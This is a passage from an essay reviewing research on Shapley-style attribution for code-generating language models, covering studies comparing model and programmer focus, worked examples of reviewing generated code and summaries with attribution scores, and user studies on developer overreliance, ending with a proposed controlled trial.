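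CodeQ then assigns the tokens to programming categories and counts them over thousands of rationales. The researchers applied it to Python completion with codeparrot-small (110 million parameters) and to Java test generation with BART-large (400 million). They conclude that codeparrot-small relies more on shallow cues such as indentation than on the logic of the program. On prompts with a signature and part of a function, tokens in the category "structural" appeared in rationales about 69,000 times, while tokens for loops appeared 261 times. The published tables have no separate row for indentation.

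These counts don't correct for how often each kind of token occurs. A function may contain dozens of names and line breaks but only one `for`, so loops would be rare in rationales even if the model used every one. The categories rank differently by the median probability associated with each, which the same table also gives. By that measure, the small model doesn't neglect logic, since the median is 0.092 for loops and 0.070 for conditionals, compared with 0.064 for structural tokens and 0.058 for punctuation.

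In a survey, 37 researchers and students selected the tokens they held responsible for parts of ten generated outputs, eight of which contained errors. The overlap between their selections and CodeQ's rationales, measured as the number of shared tokens divided by the number in either set, was 0.074 for completion and 0.306 for tests. Differences in set size lower this measure, so if a person picks four tokens and the rationale contains all four among twenty, the overlap is only 0.2. The paper doesn't report the overlap between participants, so it's unclear how much of the gap reflects disagreement among them.

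The participants then saw the rationales, and 53.6 percent agreed with those for completion, although they had picked hardly any of the tokens in them. People evidently accept explanations they would not have produced, so an explanation passes much more easily when they are asked afterwards whether it looks right than when it is compared with the choices they made beforehand.

### What carries over to newer models

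The three studies all found a poor match, though they used different tasks, records of human focus and attribution methods. It is therefore fairly safe to say that, for code models up to about 2023, common attribution methods did not reproduce programmers' priorities. None of the studies first established that its scores were faithful to the model, so the mismatch doesn't show that the models reasoned very differently from programmers. Apart from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models had at most 15.5 billion parameters, and many could barely do the task, so the percentages may not hold for the models developers use in late 2026.

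The closest study to a replication on newer models uses a different task. In *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B the faulty function and bug report for each of 319 real bugs in Python and Java. They removed different combinations of sections from the reports, compared the patches using CodeBLEU, and estimated Shapley values. In all three models, the bug description had a larger share of the attribution when the patch was correct. Version information had a larger share when the patch was wrong, though this difference was not significant for gpt-oss-20b.

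For 100 of the reports, four experienced developers rated the sections and picked out key phrases. Ehsani and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's repairs succeeded more often when its scores were closer to the developers' choices. Li and colleagues had found no such link for summaries. The later result may reflect the task, since a patch is right or wrong while a summary can be good in several ways. It may also reflect the reports, because a clear description could make a bug easier to fix and the important phrases obvious to everyone. Alignment would then be correlated with success without causing it.

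The size of the features also affects this comparison. The 319 reports had 750 sections, or 2.4 each on average. In a report with only two sections, the model's top two and the developer's top two are always the same. Because the scores in each report add up to 100, a description that is the only section always scores 100. The phrase-level comparison is less affected by this. It is based on removing one component at a time, and in 64 of the 319 bugs no single removal changed Qwen3-32B's patch. The function itself may have been enough to find the fix, or the report may have repeated the essential facts.

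Su and McMillan tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, on predicting the next five tokens a programmer would look at, using the scanpaths of 27 programmers summarizing code. Both models were right about 5 percent of the time or less, while a model with 350 million parameters reached 22 percent after training on gaze data. This shows that small commercial models are poor at predicting where people look, but a model could still depend on the code people look at when it writes a summary.

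One can also compare people and models without attribution, by checking whether they struggle with the same code. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) used 20 short functions, in versions that behave identically but are harder to read. Fifty students had tried to predict the functions' output. Small models trained to reason step by step tended to struggle with the same versions as the students. Models trained only to follow instructions or write code showed almost no such pattern.

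| Version of the code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Beginners | Most experienced students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 63.8% | 34.2% | 40.5% |
| Meaningless names | 64.2% | 26.7% | 44.0% |
| Misleading names | 51.8% | 26.3% | 55.6% |

The model did as well without meaningful names as with them, but misleading names reduced its accuracy by 12 points. Editing the names revealed this difference, which a token score for each name could easily have missed. The experienced students did better with misleading names, though the groups were small and the gain may be chance.

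## Reading an attribution while reviewing code or a summary

Vitale and colleagues describe how an attribution might help a developer review whether generated code meets the requirements in the prompt. In their example, the prompt is for a file-search tool that ignores case, handles large files efficiently and sorts the results by relevance. The sorting requirement gets a high score and "ignore case" a low one, so the developer rewords the case requirement, generates the code again and checks the new scores.

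Suppose the model returned this function for a folder of text files:

```python
def search_files(folder, text):
    results = []
    for name in os.listdir(folder):
        count = 0
        with open(os.path.join(folder, name)) as f:
            for line in f:
                count += line.count(text)
        if count > 0:
            results.append((count, name))
    results.sort()
    return [name for count, name in results]
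```

With invented scores, the review might look like this:

| Requirement | Score | Does the code meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the files for a piece of text | 62% | Yes, if the text is within one line |
| Sort the results by relevance | 31% | No, files with the fewest matches come first |
| Handle large files efficiently | 5% | Yes, it reads one line at a time |
| Ignore case | 2% | No, "error" doesn't match "Error" |

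The four requirements cover every combination of score (high or low) and outcome (met or unmet). The last column comes from reading the code and can't be worked out from the scores.

### What a low score leaves open

Vitale and colleagues write that a negligible score may mean the model ignored the requirement or would have produced the right code without it. There are at least three other possible explanations. The prompt may state the same requirement elsewhere, or contain something that overrides it. The requirement may also have changed the program's behavior through an edit too small to change the CodeBLEU score much.

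Regenerating the code can separate these explanations. The developer writes a test with mixed capitals, removes different parts of the prompt, and generates ten programs from each version. Ideally, the number that pass would follow one of these patterns:

| Explanation for the low score | Full prompt | Without "ignore case" | Without other text about case | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores the requirement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
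| Other text overrides it | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The model would meet it anyway | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The prompt also states it elsewhere | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| It matters but changes little code | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Real counts will be less tidy, and a difference between ten passes and seven could easily be chance.

In the "ignore case" example, the developer can reject the function without this analysis, because the code never converts anything to lowercase and one test confirms the fault. Finding out why the fault occurred matters mainly if the developer plans to reuse the prompt.

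A model can be insensitive to a requirement in its prompt. In *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-based Code Generation*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, for code to count the lowercase letters in a string. When they changed "lowercase" to "uppercase", the code stayed the same. They suspect that the model was combining memorized pieces of its training data. A reviewer can check for this by reversing a requirement in the prompt. If "ignore case" and "match case exactly" produce the same program, the model isn't responding to that requirement.

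Text that overrides an instruction is often an example or a test. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that models wrote correct code more often when the prompt included test cases, even with an instruction not to use them. In the file-search prompt, a sample result that lists only exact matches could outweigh the words "ignore case". The developer would then have to correct the sample, because stating the requirement more forcefully might not help.

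The low score for large files probably has a different cause. Reading a file line by line is standard Python, so the model may well have done it without being asked. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements left out of prompts for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. In 41.1 percent of cases, the model still met the missing requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The figure was 65.2 percent for requirements taken from existing developer prompts, but 22.9 percent for those that apply only in certain situations. The numbers may differ for writing code, but the results make it a serious possibility that the model would have met any low-scoring requirement without being asked.

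A requirement that has no influence on today's model may still prevent a fault after the next update. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of the same models and found that compliance fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Deleting the requirement to shorten the prompt therefore saves little and carries some risk.

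### What a high score leaves open

The sorting requirement shaped the code. It is probably why the function counts the matches and stores each count with a file name, instead of stopping at the first match as a plain search could. But the function sorts the counts in ascending order, so the least relevant file comes first. Changing `results.sort()` to `results.sort(reverse=True)` would fix this, and the attribution for the corrected program could be almost identical.

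A test with two files, one with a single match and one with five, exposes the mistake. Regenerating the code without the requirement would only confirm that the requirement affects the code, which the score already suggests.

A requirement can also have a high score and still be unmet for other reasons. The model may have interpreted "relevance" differently from the developer, who wanted the most recent files first. No test can settle which meaning is right until the developer decides. The score may also come from another instruction in the same feature. If the feature is "sort by relevance and return a list of names", the return format could account for most of its influence, and splitting the feature would show whether it does.

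The function searches one line at a time, so it misses a phrase that continues on the next line. A developer is more likely to stop checking the search than any other requirement, because it has a high score and works in simple cases, but the score doesn't justify skipping a test for phrases split across lines.

### Percentages without a total, and scores without lines

Attribution percentages don't show the size of the total effect, which matters most when a request comes with other code. Coding assistants often send the surrounding file with the request, and an attribution tool may keep that file in every coalition. If the file already contains a similar function, the model may copy its structure almost regardless of the request.

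Suppose removing all four requirements lowers the similarity by only 0.1. The attribution could still give sorting 31 percent, but its Shapley value would be just 0.031. A developer who saw only the percentages might reword the request when the surrounding code matters far more. Showing the total drop in similarity next to the percentages would prevent that mistake.

The scores also don't connect a requirement to the lines it affected, a connection that one participant in Vitale and colleagues' survey asked for. The simplest way to find it is to generate the program with and without the sorting requirement and compare the two versions line by line, though some differences may be incidental.

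Another way is to score one part of the output at a time. *TokenShapley* does this for chosen keywords in a reply, such as numbers or names. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* shows how to do it with teacher forcing. In its example, the user supplies the input "I know many people who are [target]" and the output "They love their vodka!", and the software scores each input token's contribution to "vodka".

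Since the user supplies the output, this method can also examine code the model failed to write. The developer could add the missing `.lower()` to the function and measure how much "ignore case" raises the probability of that token. A rise from 0.01 to 0.4 would mean the requirement affected the model, but not enough to change the output. A rise from 0.01 to 0.02 would mean it had almost no effect. Like all teacher forcing, this requires access to token probabilities.

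Some development tools record which prompts led to a line of code, but they don't measure the prompts' influence on it. According to *Tracybot* (2026), Git AI and Cursor Blame link each line to the session that produced it, while PromptTrace links it to a single prompt. That prompt may be just "go ahead" if the plan is in an earlier message, so Tracybot stores the planning prompt along with the one that started the change. A reviewer can use these records to find the request behind `results.sort()`, but not to tell whether the words "by relevance" affected it.

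### A summary that omits a side effect

Reviewing a summary raises similar problems. Take this function:

```python
def load_settings(path):
    with open(path) as f:
        settings = json.load(f)
    os.remove(path)
    return settings
```

A function reads settings from a JSON file, deletes the file with `os.remove`, and returns the settings. A model summarizes the function as "Reads settings from a JSON file and returns them." The summary is accurate but omits the deletion, so anyone who relies on it will be surprised when the file disappears. If the `os.remove` line has an attribution score near zero, the model may have missed the deletion, or it may have left it out as a detail that didn't belong in a short summary.

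The attribution can't distinguish between these explanations because FeatureSHAP scores only the parts of the function, not the accompanying instruction. If that instruction asks for one sentence, the summary may omit the deletion because of the length limit. The developer can generate a longer summary, or ask explicitly for side effects, and see whether the deletion appears.

The `os.remove` line can have a high score even if the summary doesn't mention the deletion. With the line present, the model might write "Reads temporary settings", and without it just "Reads settings". The line has influenced the summary, but a reader doesn't learn that the function deletes the file. Conversely, if the function were called `load_and_delete`, the summary might mention the deletion even though the line had a low score, because the name conveys the same information.

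Running the function on a copy of a settings file shows that it deletes the file, but the developer still has to compare this with the summary. For a function this short, reading the code is quicker than any of these checks. Scores could help more in a long function, where a developer could search the low-scoring statements for file operations, network calls and changes to shared data that the summary should have mentioned.

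### Rewording the requirement and checking the scores again

In the loop that Vitale and colleagues propose, the developer emphasizes the neglected requirement, regenerates the code and uses FeatureSHAP to verify that the model now relies on it. Suppose the developer writes "The search must ignore case", and the new program differs in one line:

```python
count += line.count(text.lower())
```

The model has converted the search text to lowercase but not the line it searches. Deleting the requirement would now remove the call to `.lower()`, so its score could well rise. The results are no better:

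| Text in the file | Search for | Should match | First program | New program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Error | yes | yes | no |
| error | Error | yes | no | yes |
| Error | error | yes | no | no |

Both programs pass one of three tests, but the new one fails to find an exact match, which the first could do. A developer who took the higher score as confirmation would accept a program that is arguably worse. An unused parameter called `ignore_case` could raise the score in the same way without changing the results.

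Scores from before and after the rewording aren't strictly comparable, because each attribution measures similarity to the program generated from its own full prompt, and the two programs differ. A requirement's percentage can also rise because the other requirements have lost influence. For example, a Shapley value of 0.02 is 4 percent of a total of 0.5 but 20 percent of a total of 0.1.

The loop can also lead a developer to keep rewording a prompt that already works. If the developer adds a reminder at the end of the prompt and leaves the original sentence in place, the model may write a correct program. But leave-one-out would give both sentences a score near zero, because either one is enough on its own.

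Rewording one requirement can also affect the others. Yang and colleagues found that performance could drop by 19 percent as a prompt specified more requirements. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), a study of ten models, includes a case in which making a well-formed prompt vaguer changed the output from incorrect to correct code. After any change to the prompt, the developer should rerun the tests for every requirement.

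Tests should also decide when the loop ends. To study prompt detail, *More Than a Score* (2025) generates code from more and less specific versions of a prompt, runs hidden tests on it and plots the average pass rate against the level of detail. A developer can do the same on a small scale by comparing the pass rates of the old and new wording over several runs. If the test for letter case keeps failing, the attribution is worth consulting, since a high score for a sample result, for instance, would suggest where the conflict lies. If nobody will generate the program again, adding `.lower()` in two places is quicker than revising the prompt.

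### Counterfactual explanations and causal analysis

Some questions in a review call for a different kind of explanation:

| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| Which parts of this prompt affect the output most? | Shapley attribution |
| Which parts give the output a particular property? | Prompt counterfactual |
| What edit to this code would make a classifier withdraw its warning? | Code counterfactual |
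| Which style of prompt leads to better code on average? | Causal analysis |

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would change the result. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the idea to models whose output varies from run to run. The user chooses a property, a way to measure it over several outputs, and a threshold. The explanation is a set of prompt parts whose removal moves the measurement across the threshold, with no unnecessary parts in the set.

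In the simplest example, GPT-2 receives the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. Most of the stories are negative in tone, but some are positive, so comparing one run with "horrible" to one without it would prove little. Over 100 runs without the word, the average tone score rises above zero, so "horrible" is the explanation for the negative tone.

The algorithm first replaces each part of the prompt separately with underscores. It then tries masking combinations of the parts that were not enough on their own. In a case study on sentiment, where the parts were sentences, explanations averaged about 2.2 sentences, so removing just one was often not enough.

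For a file search that ignores case, the property could be passing the mixed-case test, and the threshold could be half of the generated programs. If two sentences both ask the model to ignore case, masking either one alone would have no effect but masking both would, so the algorithm would return the pair. Leave-one-out would miss the pair. The result also concerns the behavior the developer cares about rather than general similarity. With ten programs per version, checking four requirements and all their pairs could take 110 runs, including those for the original prompt.

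If the model ignores case by default, there may be no explanation to find. Goethals and colleagues also stress that users can't tell from an explanation what to do next. For example, someone who wants a horrible story can't solve the problem by deleting "horrible" from the prompt. Their case studies covered political leaning, toxicity and sentiment, so how well the method works on code is not yet known.

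*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Dillig and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for explaining classifiers that flag code changes during review. The method replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a masked language model until the classifier's prediction changes. In one example, a classifier flags a change as a possible slowdown. Replacing the call `genHandle` with `genSimple` removes the warning, so the developer knows which call to investigate first. A Shapley score could also highlight that call but wouldn't suggest an alternative.

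In a test of the explanations, three users at Facebook judged whether 30 predictions were right, and they were correct in 26 cases. They often took a senseless replacement as a sign that the prediction was wrong. The test didn't include users who saw no explanation, so it isn't clear how much the explanations helped. Applying the method to the file-search function would require a classifier that judges some property of the function, such as whether it is likely to be slow.

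Ji and colleagues address a question that a single review can't answer. They used GPT-3.5 to rephrase programming problems with instructions such as "make it shorter" or "make it more formal", then measured the wording of the prompts and the quality of the resulting code. From 6,000 data points, an algorithm estimated a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. They used it to calculate average treatment effects:

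$$\text{ATE}=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X=0)]$$

Here $Y$ is a measure of the code, such as its pass rate, and $do(X=1)$ means applying a rephrasing instruction rather than observing prompts that already have that style. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, longer and more formal prompts tended to make the code less similar to the reference solutions, while shorter and more fluent ones had the opposite effect.

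A team could use such results to design a prompt template, but an average over thousands of problems doesn't explain why a particular function fails to meet a requirement. The causal claims also need more support. Ji and colleagues checked their graphs mainly by how well the graphs predicted the code measures, but they also give an example of a model that predicts perfectly and still gets the causal effect wrong. A team considering a shorter template could test it by randomly assigning tasks to the old or new template and comparing how often the code passes its tests.

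## Measuring whether explanations improve developers' decisions

The developer reviewing `search_files` was assumed to know what a score doesn't show and to run the tests anyway. Other developers might check less carefully because the colors look reassuring. Vitale and colleagues conclude from a survey that FeatureSHAP helps practitioners make more informed decisions.

### The FeatureSHAP survey

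The researchers recruited 37 people from their own academic network. Eighteen were doctoral students, eight were master's students and only seven (19 percent) worked in industry, although the paper's introduction describes the whole group as professionals.

Each participant rated six explanations, three of generated code and three of summaries. GPT-4.1-nano wrote the outputs. For each task, the researchers chose one short, one medium and one long input. Participants saw the input, the output and a percentage for each feature, with darker colors for higher scores. They then answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 5. This is the version for summaries:

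| Question | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Are the "most intensely highlighted parts" also the most important ones behind the summary? | Faithfulness |
| "To what extent did the highlighting help you understand the model's output?" | Usefulness |
| "Did the highlighting help determine if the summary aligns with the input code?" | Usefulness |
| "Would the highlighting assist you in accepting, modifying, or rejecting the generated summary?" | Usefulness |

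Participants who gave a score below 4 on the first question could suggest a different ranking of the features. There was also space for reasons and comments.

The overall median rating was 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness on both tasks. One code generation example had a median faithfulness rating of 3. The median usefulness rating for each example was 4, except for the second example in each task. Within each example, the faithfulness and usefulness ratings did not differ significantly. Vitale and colleagues infer that participants found faithful explanations useful. But participants may instead have formed one general impression of each explanation and repeated it in every answer.

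Many comments were favorable. One participant found it "super easy to see" what the model had focused on. Another noticed that the model had put more emphasis on the initialization than on the regular-expression code, and would reword the prompt accordingly. Some comments were critical. One participant wrote that the highlighting "sometimes misses key requirements", and another that it misrepresented the importance of features in a summary. Most seriously, one participant worried that they "might mistakenly accept generated code that does the highlighting things well" and overlook the rest.

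Vitale and colleagues reply that "explanations serve as decision aids, not as decision replacements". They want to support developers' reasoning, not encourage automatic acceptance. The aim is reasonable, but the survey didn't record whether people use the highlights this way. One favorable comment, that the highlighting helps to understand "whether the model tackled all the requirements in the prompt", suggests that some may not. An attribution can't show this, as we saw when the file search sorted its results wrongly.

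### What the ratings measured

The "faithfulness" ratings measure plausibility, because participants could compare the highlights only with their own idea of what mattered. One participant praised an explanation because the parts with the greatest weight "are precisely the important ones". By that standard, a faithful attribution would get a poor rating if it showed that a model had copied its summary from an incorrect comment.

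For the same reason, the median of 3 doesn't show that the attribution in that example was unfaithful. The model may have depended on something participants considered unimportant. Normalization could also have shifted or clipped the scores, so that a requirement that influenced the code appeared with no color. Participants would then have been right to think it was missing.

The usefulness questions measured only opinions. Participants didn't accept or reject anything, and nobody timed them. Vitale and colleagues weren't interested in whether the six outputs were correct, so the answers can't show whether the highlights led anyone toward the right decision. Participants also saw only FeatureSHAP's highlights, with no comparison to TokenSHAP's scores, random scores or an output without an explanation. Any neat coloring of a prompt might get a median rating of 4, especially from people who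 know the researchers.

### Preferring SHAP and still distrusting the model

Kou and colleagues did compare several explanations. They showed 22 students, who had 5.6 years of programming experience on average, eight task descriptions and the code that CodeGen had written for each. Every description appeared with three sets of highlights, from SHAP, from gradients multiplied by the input, and from attention weights. Each set marked the ten highest-scoring tokens. The researchers hid the names of the methods and randomized their order. Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7:

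| Statement | SHAP | Gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keywords match my own focus | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.62 |
| I want to see this when I work with such models | 5.04 | 4.56 | 3.48 |

SHAP scored 0.59 points higher than gradients and 1.26 points higher than attention weights on the remaining statement, that the highlights explained why the model succeeded or failed.

The first row is odd because the same paper also measured how well each method matched keywords labeled by programmers, and gradients did better. For CodeGen's ten highest-scoring tokens, gradients had an F1 of 49.2 percent and SHAP 41.1 percent, yet the students felt that SHAP was closer to their own focus. Eight tasks may not represent the full set of 1,138, and the students may care about different words from the labelers. But if people can't reliably report which highlights match their own reading, their reports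 about what a model depends on internally deserve even less weight.

After seeing the explanations, 14 of the 22 participants still said they lacked trust in the model. Some wanted to see reference code or a link between parts of the input and parts of the output. CodeGen solved only 23.7 percent of the tasks on its first attempt, so distrust was sensible. Kou and colleagues treat this distrust as a shortcoming to fix with richer explanations, but an explanation that persuaded these participants to trust the model would have made their decisions worse. Trust is useful only if it is higher for correct outputs than for incorrect ones, and a single question about the model as a whole can't measure that.

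### People preferred the explanation that hid more mistakes

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether preferences predict performance. In their task, which did not involve code, participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and was right 75 percent of the time. Its explanations were either a list of the ingredients it had recognized or four photographs of similar meals. Of the 102 participants in the final analysis, 65 saw explanations, and each of them used both kinds.

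| | Ingredient lists | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Correct answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Participants also trusted the ingredient lists more and found them more helpful, although people caught considerably more of the AI's mistakes with the photographs. Someone relying on a survey would therefore have chosen the lists. Overall accuracy would hardly have revealed the difference either. With three right recommendations for every wrong one, overall accuracy is about 73 percent for the lists and 74 percent for the photographs.

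The experiment included the comparison groups that the FeatureSHAP survey lacked. People were right 46 percent of the time without AI, 68 percent with recommendations alone, and 74 percent with explanations added. The explanations helped, but someone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the food would have scored 75 percent. A study of code review should report the same baseline.

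Buçinca and colleagues also asked a separate group to predict what the AI would decide, a common way to evaluate explanations. These participants preferred the photographs, probably because predicting the AI's decisions forces people to study its explanations, while people making their own decisions can ignore them. Even asking people to think aloud seemed to change their preferences. Participants in the FeatureSHAP survey also had to examine the highlights to answer the questions, whereas a developer with a deadline may only glance at the darkest color.

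### Highlighting uncertain code

The closest controlled study of highlighting in code is *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, by Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023). Thirty programmers at a large technology company each corrected three Python functions that Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, had written in 2022. Each participant saw one function with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens to which Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same code. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same number of characters, 205 and 203 across the three functions.

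| Average result | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rating of the highlights, 1 to 7 | none | 2.93 | 3.92 |

With edit-based highlights, participants were significantly faster than with probability-based ones and added significantly fewer characters than without highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The ten-minute limit per task probably made the results less clear, because 70 percent of participants ran out of time without highlights or with probability-based ones.

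The probability highlights accurately showed the model's uncertainty, because the probabilities came directly from the model, but they did not help programmers look for faults. They often marked function names, where many choices would work, or the start of a loop. Even perfectly faithful Shapley scores could fail in the same way, because they measure influence rather than the likelihood of a mistake.

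The study also separates the effect of good highlights from the effect of color alone. Programmers left 73.9 percent of the low-probability tokens unchanged when these were highlighted and 76.8 percent when they weren't, so the color made little difference. For tokens that others had edited, highlighting lowered the share left unchanged from 53.5 to 35.3 percent. Programmers apparently followed highlights that pointed to plausible corrections and ignored the rest.

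Following good highlights may lead developers to miss remaining errors. One function converted numbers to base 7 and added an extra "0" to every result. The edit-based highlight marked exactly that "0", and deleting it was enough to pass the unit tests, but the function still failed in one rare case that the tests didn't cover. Three of nine participants with this highlight missed the case, compared with three of ten with probability highlights and two of eleven with none. Those who missed it finished in 6.8 minutes with the edit-based highlight and 7.5 minutes without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues see a possible sign of overreliance but call the analysis inconclusive, and I agree that there were too few participants to tell.

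All three functions contained errors, so the study couldn't show whether highlights make programmers reject or needlessly edit correct code. Its best highlights also depended on corrections that six people had already made to the same function, and no tool can have those for new code.

### AI comments and explanations in code review

Experiments on AI-assisted code review show more clearly what happens to the parts of a program that a tool doesn't mention. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs, from misleading documentation to logic errors. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews. Each began with no existing review, a review by GPT-4, or an ideal review that listed every planted issue and that the developers believed to be automatic.

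| Starting point | Issues reported per review | Planted issues found (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.7 | 50% |
| GPT-4's review | 11.8 | 50% |
| Ideal review | 9.6 | 100% |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42 percent of the planted issues on average, so developers who started from them found few others. They kept 7.1 of GPT-4's comments per review and added about 4.7 of their own, compared with 7.7 when they started without a review. Their comments concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned. The extra issues in their reports were mostly minor. The faults GPT-4 missed included a serious one, a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of 16.

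Current models would probably find more of the planted issues, but the ideal review already listed them all, and developers who received it still saved no time because they had to check each comment against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an automatic review only after the developer has written one. Developers may not like that order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers generally preferred a tool that presented its review at the start to one that answered questions on demand, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

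Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, came closer to testing explanations themselves. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. Eighty-six Python programmers each judged ten assertions that language models had written about short functions. Half the assertions were wrong, and most of the assertions came with a plain-English comment that was accurate, too strict, too loose or simply incorrect.

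Participants accepted 74 percent of the right assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the wrong ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. The comments had no overall benefit. Poor comments reduced the odds of a correct judgment by 42 percent compared with accurate ones, which would lower an accuracy of 65 percent to about 52 percent. Yet participants were more confident with poor comments than with none (4.25 out of 5 versus 3.99).

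The figures don't carry over directly to attributions, because a comment describes what an assertion means, while an attribution describes what influenced an output. But the study design can be used for attributions too. Kaufman and colleagues knew which assertions were wrong, varied the quality of the explanations, and included a condition without any. Some newer work doesn't go as far. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of how developers review code labeled as AI-written, planted faults in the code but didn't measure whether anyone found them.

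### How highlights can raise acceptance and lower accuracy

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output because of the model or its explanation. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations prevented people from accepting wrong advice when the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile. An attribution meets that condition if it leads a developer to a test worth running. If it only highlights parts of the prompt without suggesting a test, checking takes as much work as before and may seem less necessary.

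Suppose a team reviews 200 generated functions, 140 of them right and 60 wrong. These numbers are invented:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right functions accepted | 126 | 133 |
| Wrong functions accepted | 24 | 33 |
| Wrong functions rejected | 36 | 27 |
| Correct decisions | 162 | 160 |

The highlights lead developers to accept seven more correct functions, but also nine more wrong ones. The share of accepted functions that are wrong rises from 16 to 20 percent. Developers might still rate the highlights highly, because they hesitate less and reject fewer correct functions. They won't notice the nine extra mistakes until later, if at all.

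Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate better judgment from greater willingness to accept. Its measure of discrimination is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of correct functions that developers accept, $F$ is the share of incorrect functions they accept, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Without highlights, $H$ is 0.90 and $F$ is 0.40, so $d'$ is 1.53. With highlights, $H$ is 0.95 and $F$ is 0.55, so $d'$ is 1.52. Developers accept more functions of both kinds with highlights, but they are no better at telling correct functions from incorrect ones.

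Whether that readiness pays depends on the model. If $p$ is the share of functions that are right, highlights change the share of correct decisions by

$$0.05\,p-0.15\,(1-p)$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75. If 180 of the 200 functions were right, the same acceptance rates would give 180 correct decisions with highlights and 174 without, even though developers would catch only 9 of the 20 wrong functions with highlights instead of 12. If accepting a wrong function is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, highlights help only when more than about 94 percent of functions are right. A study should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately, so that each team can weigh the two errors for itself and use its own model's success rate.

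Acceptance matters because many developers check generated code only lightly. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and 27 percent said they used unit tests. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases. These self-reports don't establish cause, but they suggest that a tool that discourages reading could do harm.

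### A trial that could settle the question

No study described here has measured how Shapley attributions change what developers accept. A suitable trial would show developers a mixture of right and wrong outputs and vary only the explanation. It needs four displays:

| Display | What the developer sees |
|---|---|
| Plain | The prompt and the code |
| List | The same, with the prompt divided into requirements |
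| Shuffled | The list, with the real percentages assigned to the wrong requirements |
| Real | The list, with the percentages where they belong |

The shuffled display is the placebo. It has the same colors and numbers as the real one, so any difference in their effects must come from the information in the scores. The list controls for the possibility that dividing a long prompt into requirements helps people check them one by one. In a trial that only compared highlights with no display, that benefit would look like an effect of the Shapley values.

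Two thirds of the functions shown to participants should be right and one third wrong, as confirmed by hidden tests. Some of the wrong functions should contain the model's own mistakes, and the rest should contain seeded defects, such as a deleted `.lower()`, so that the researchers can control where each fault lies. Half the faults should concern a requirement with a high score and half a requirement with a low one. This would directly test the survey participant's fear. If developers miss more faults in requirements with pale highlights than in those with dark ones, and the pattern follows the colors when the scores are shuffled, the highlights are steering attention away from faults.

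When a researcher seeds a defect by editing the model's function, the attribution for the original function doesn't explain the edited version. The tool has to compare the outputs from the reduced prompts with the edited function, and even then the scores are for a program the model didn't write. The trial should therefore report results for seeded defects separately from results for the model's own mistakes.

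Developers accept, change or reject each function as they would at work, and they can run it. They lose part of their payment for every faulty function they accept and a smaller part for every good one they reject. The researchers don't ask them to study the highlights or think aloud, since either could change how they use the highlights. When developers change a function, the hidden tests determine whether it now works. The researchers record how long each decision takes and ask for a confidence rating after it. At the end, they ask participants about the highlights and tell them that some scores were shuffled.

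**Size.** In a pilot by Kaufman and colleagues, participants began to lose attention after ten items. Two sessions of 12 functions each seem feasible and would give each developer six functions per display, two of them faulty. Each function should appear equally often in all four displays, but no developer should see it twice. The trial needs about 390 decisions on faulty functions per display, or roughly 200 developers, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in wrong acceptances from 40 to 50 percent. It may need more because decisions by the same person aren't independent. With 37 participants, it could reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more.

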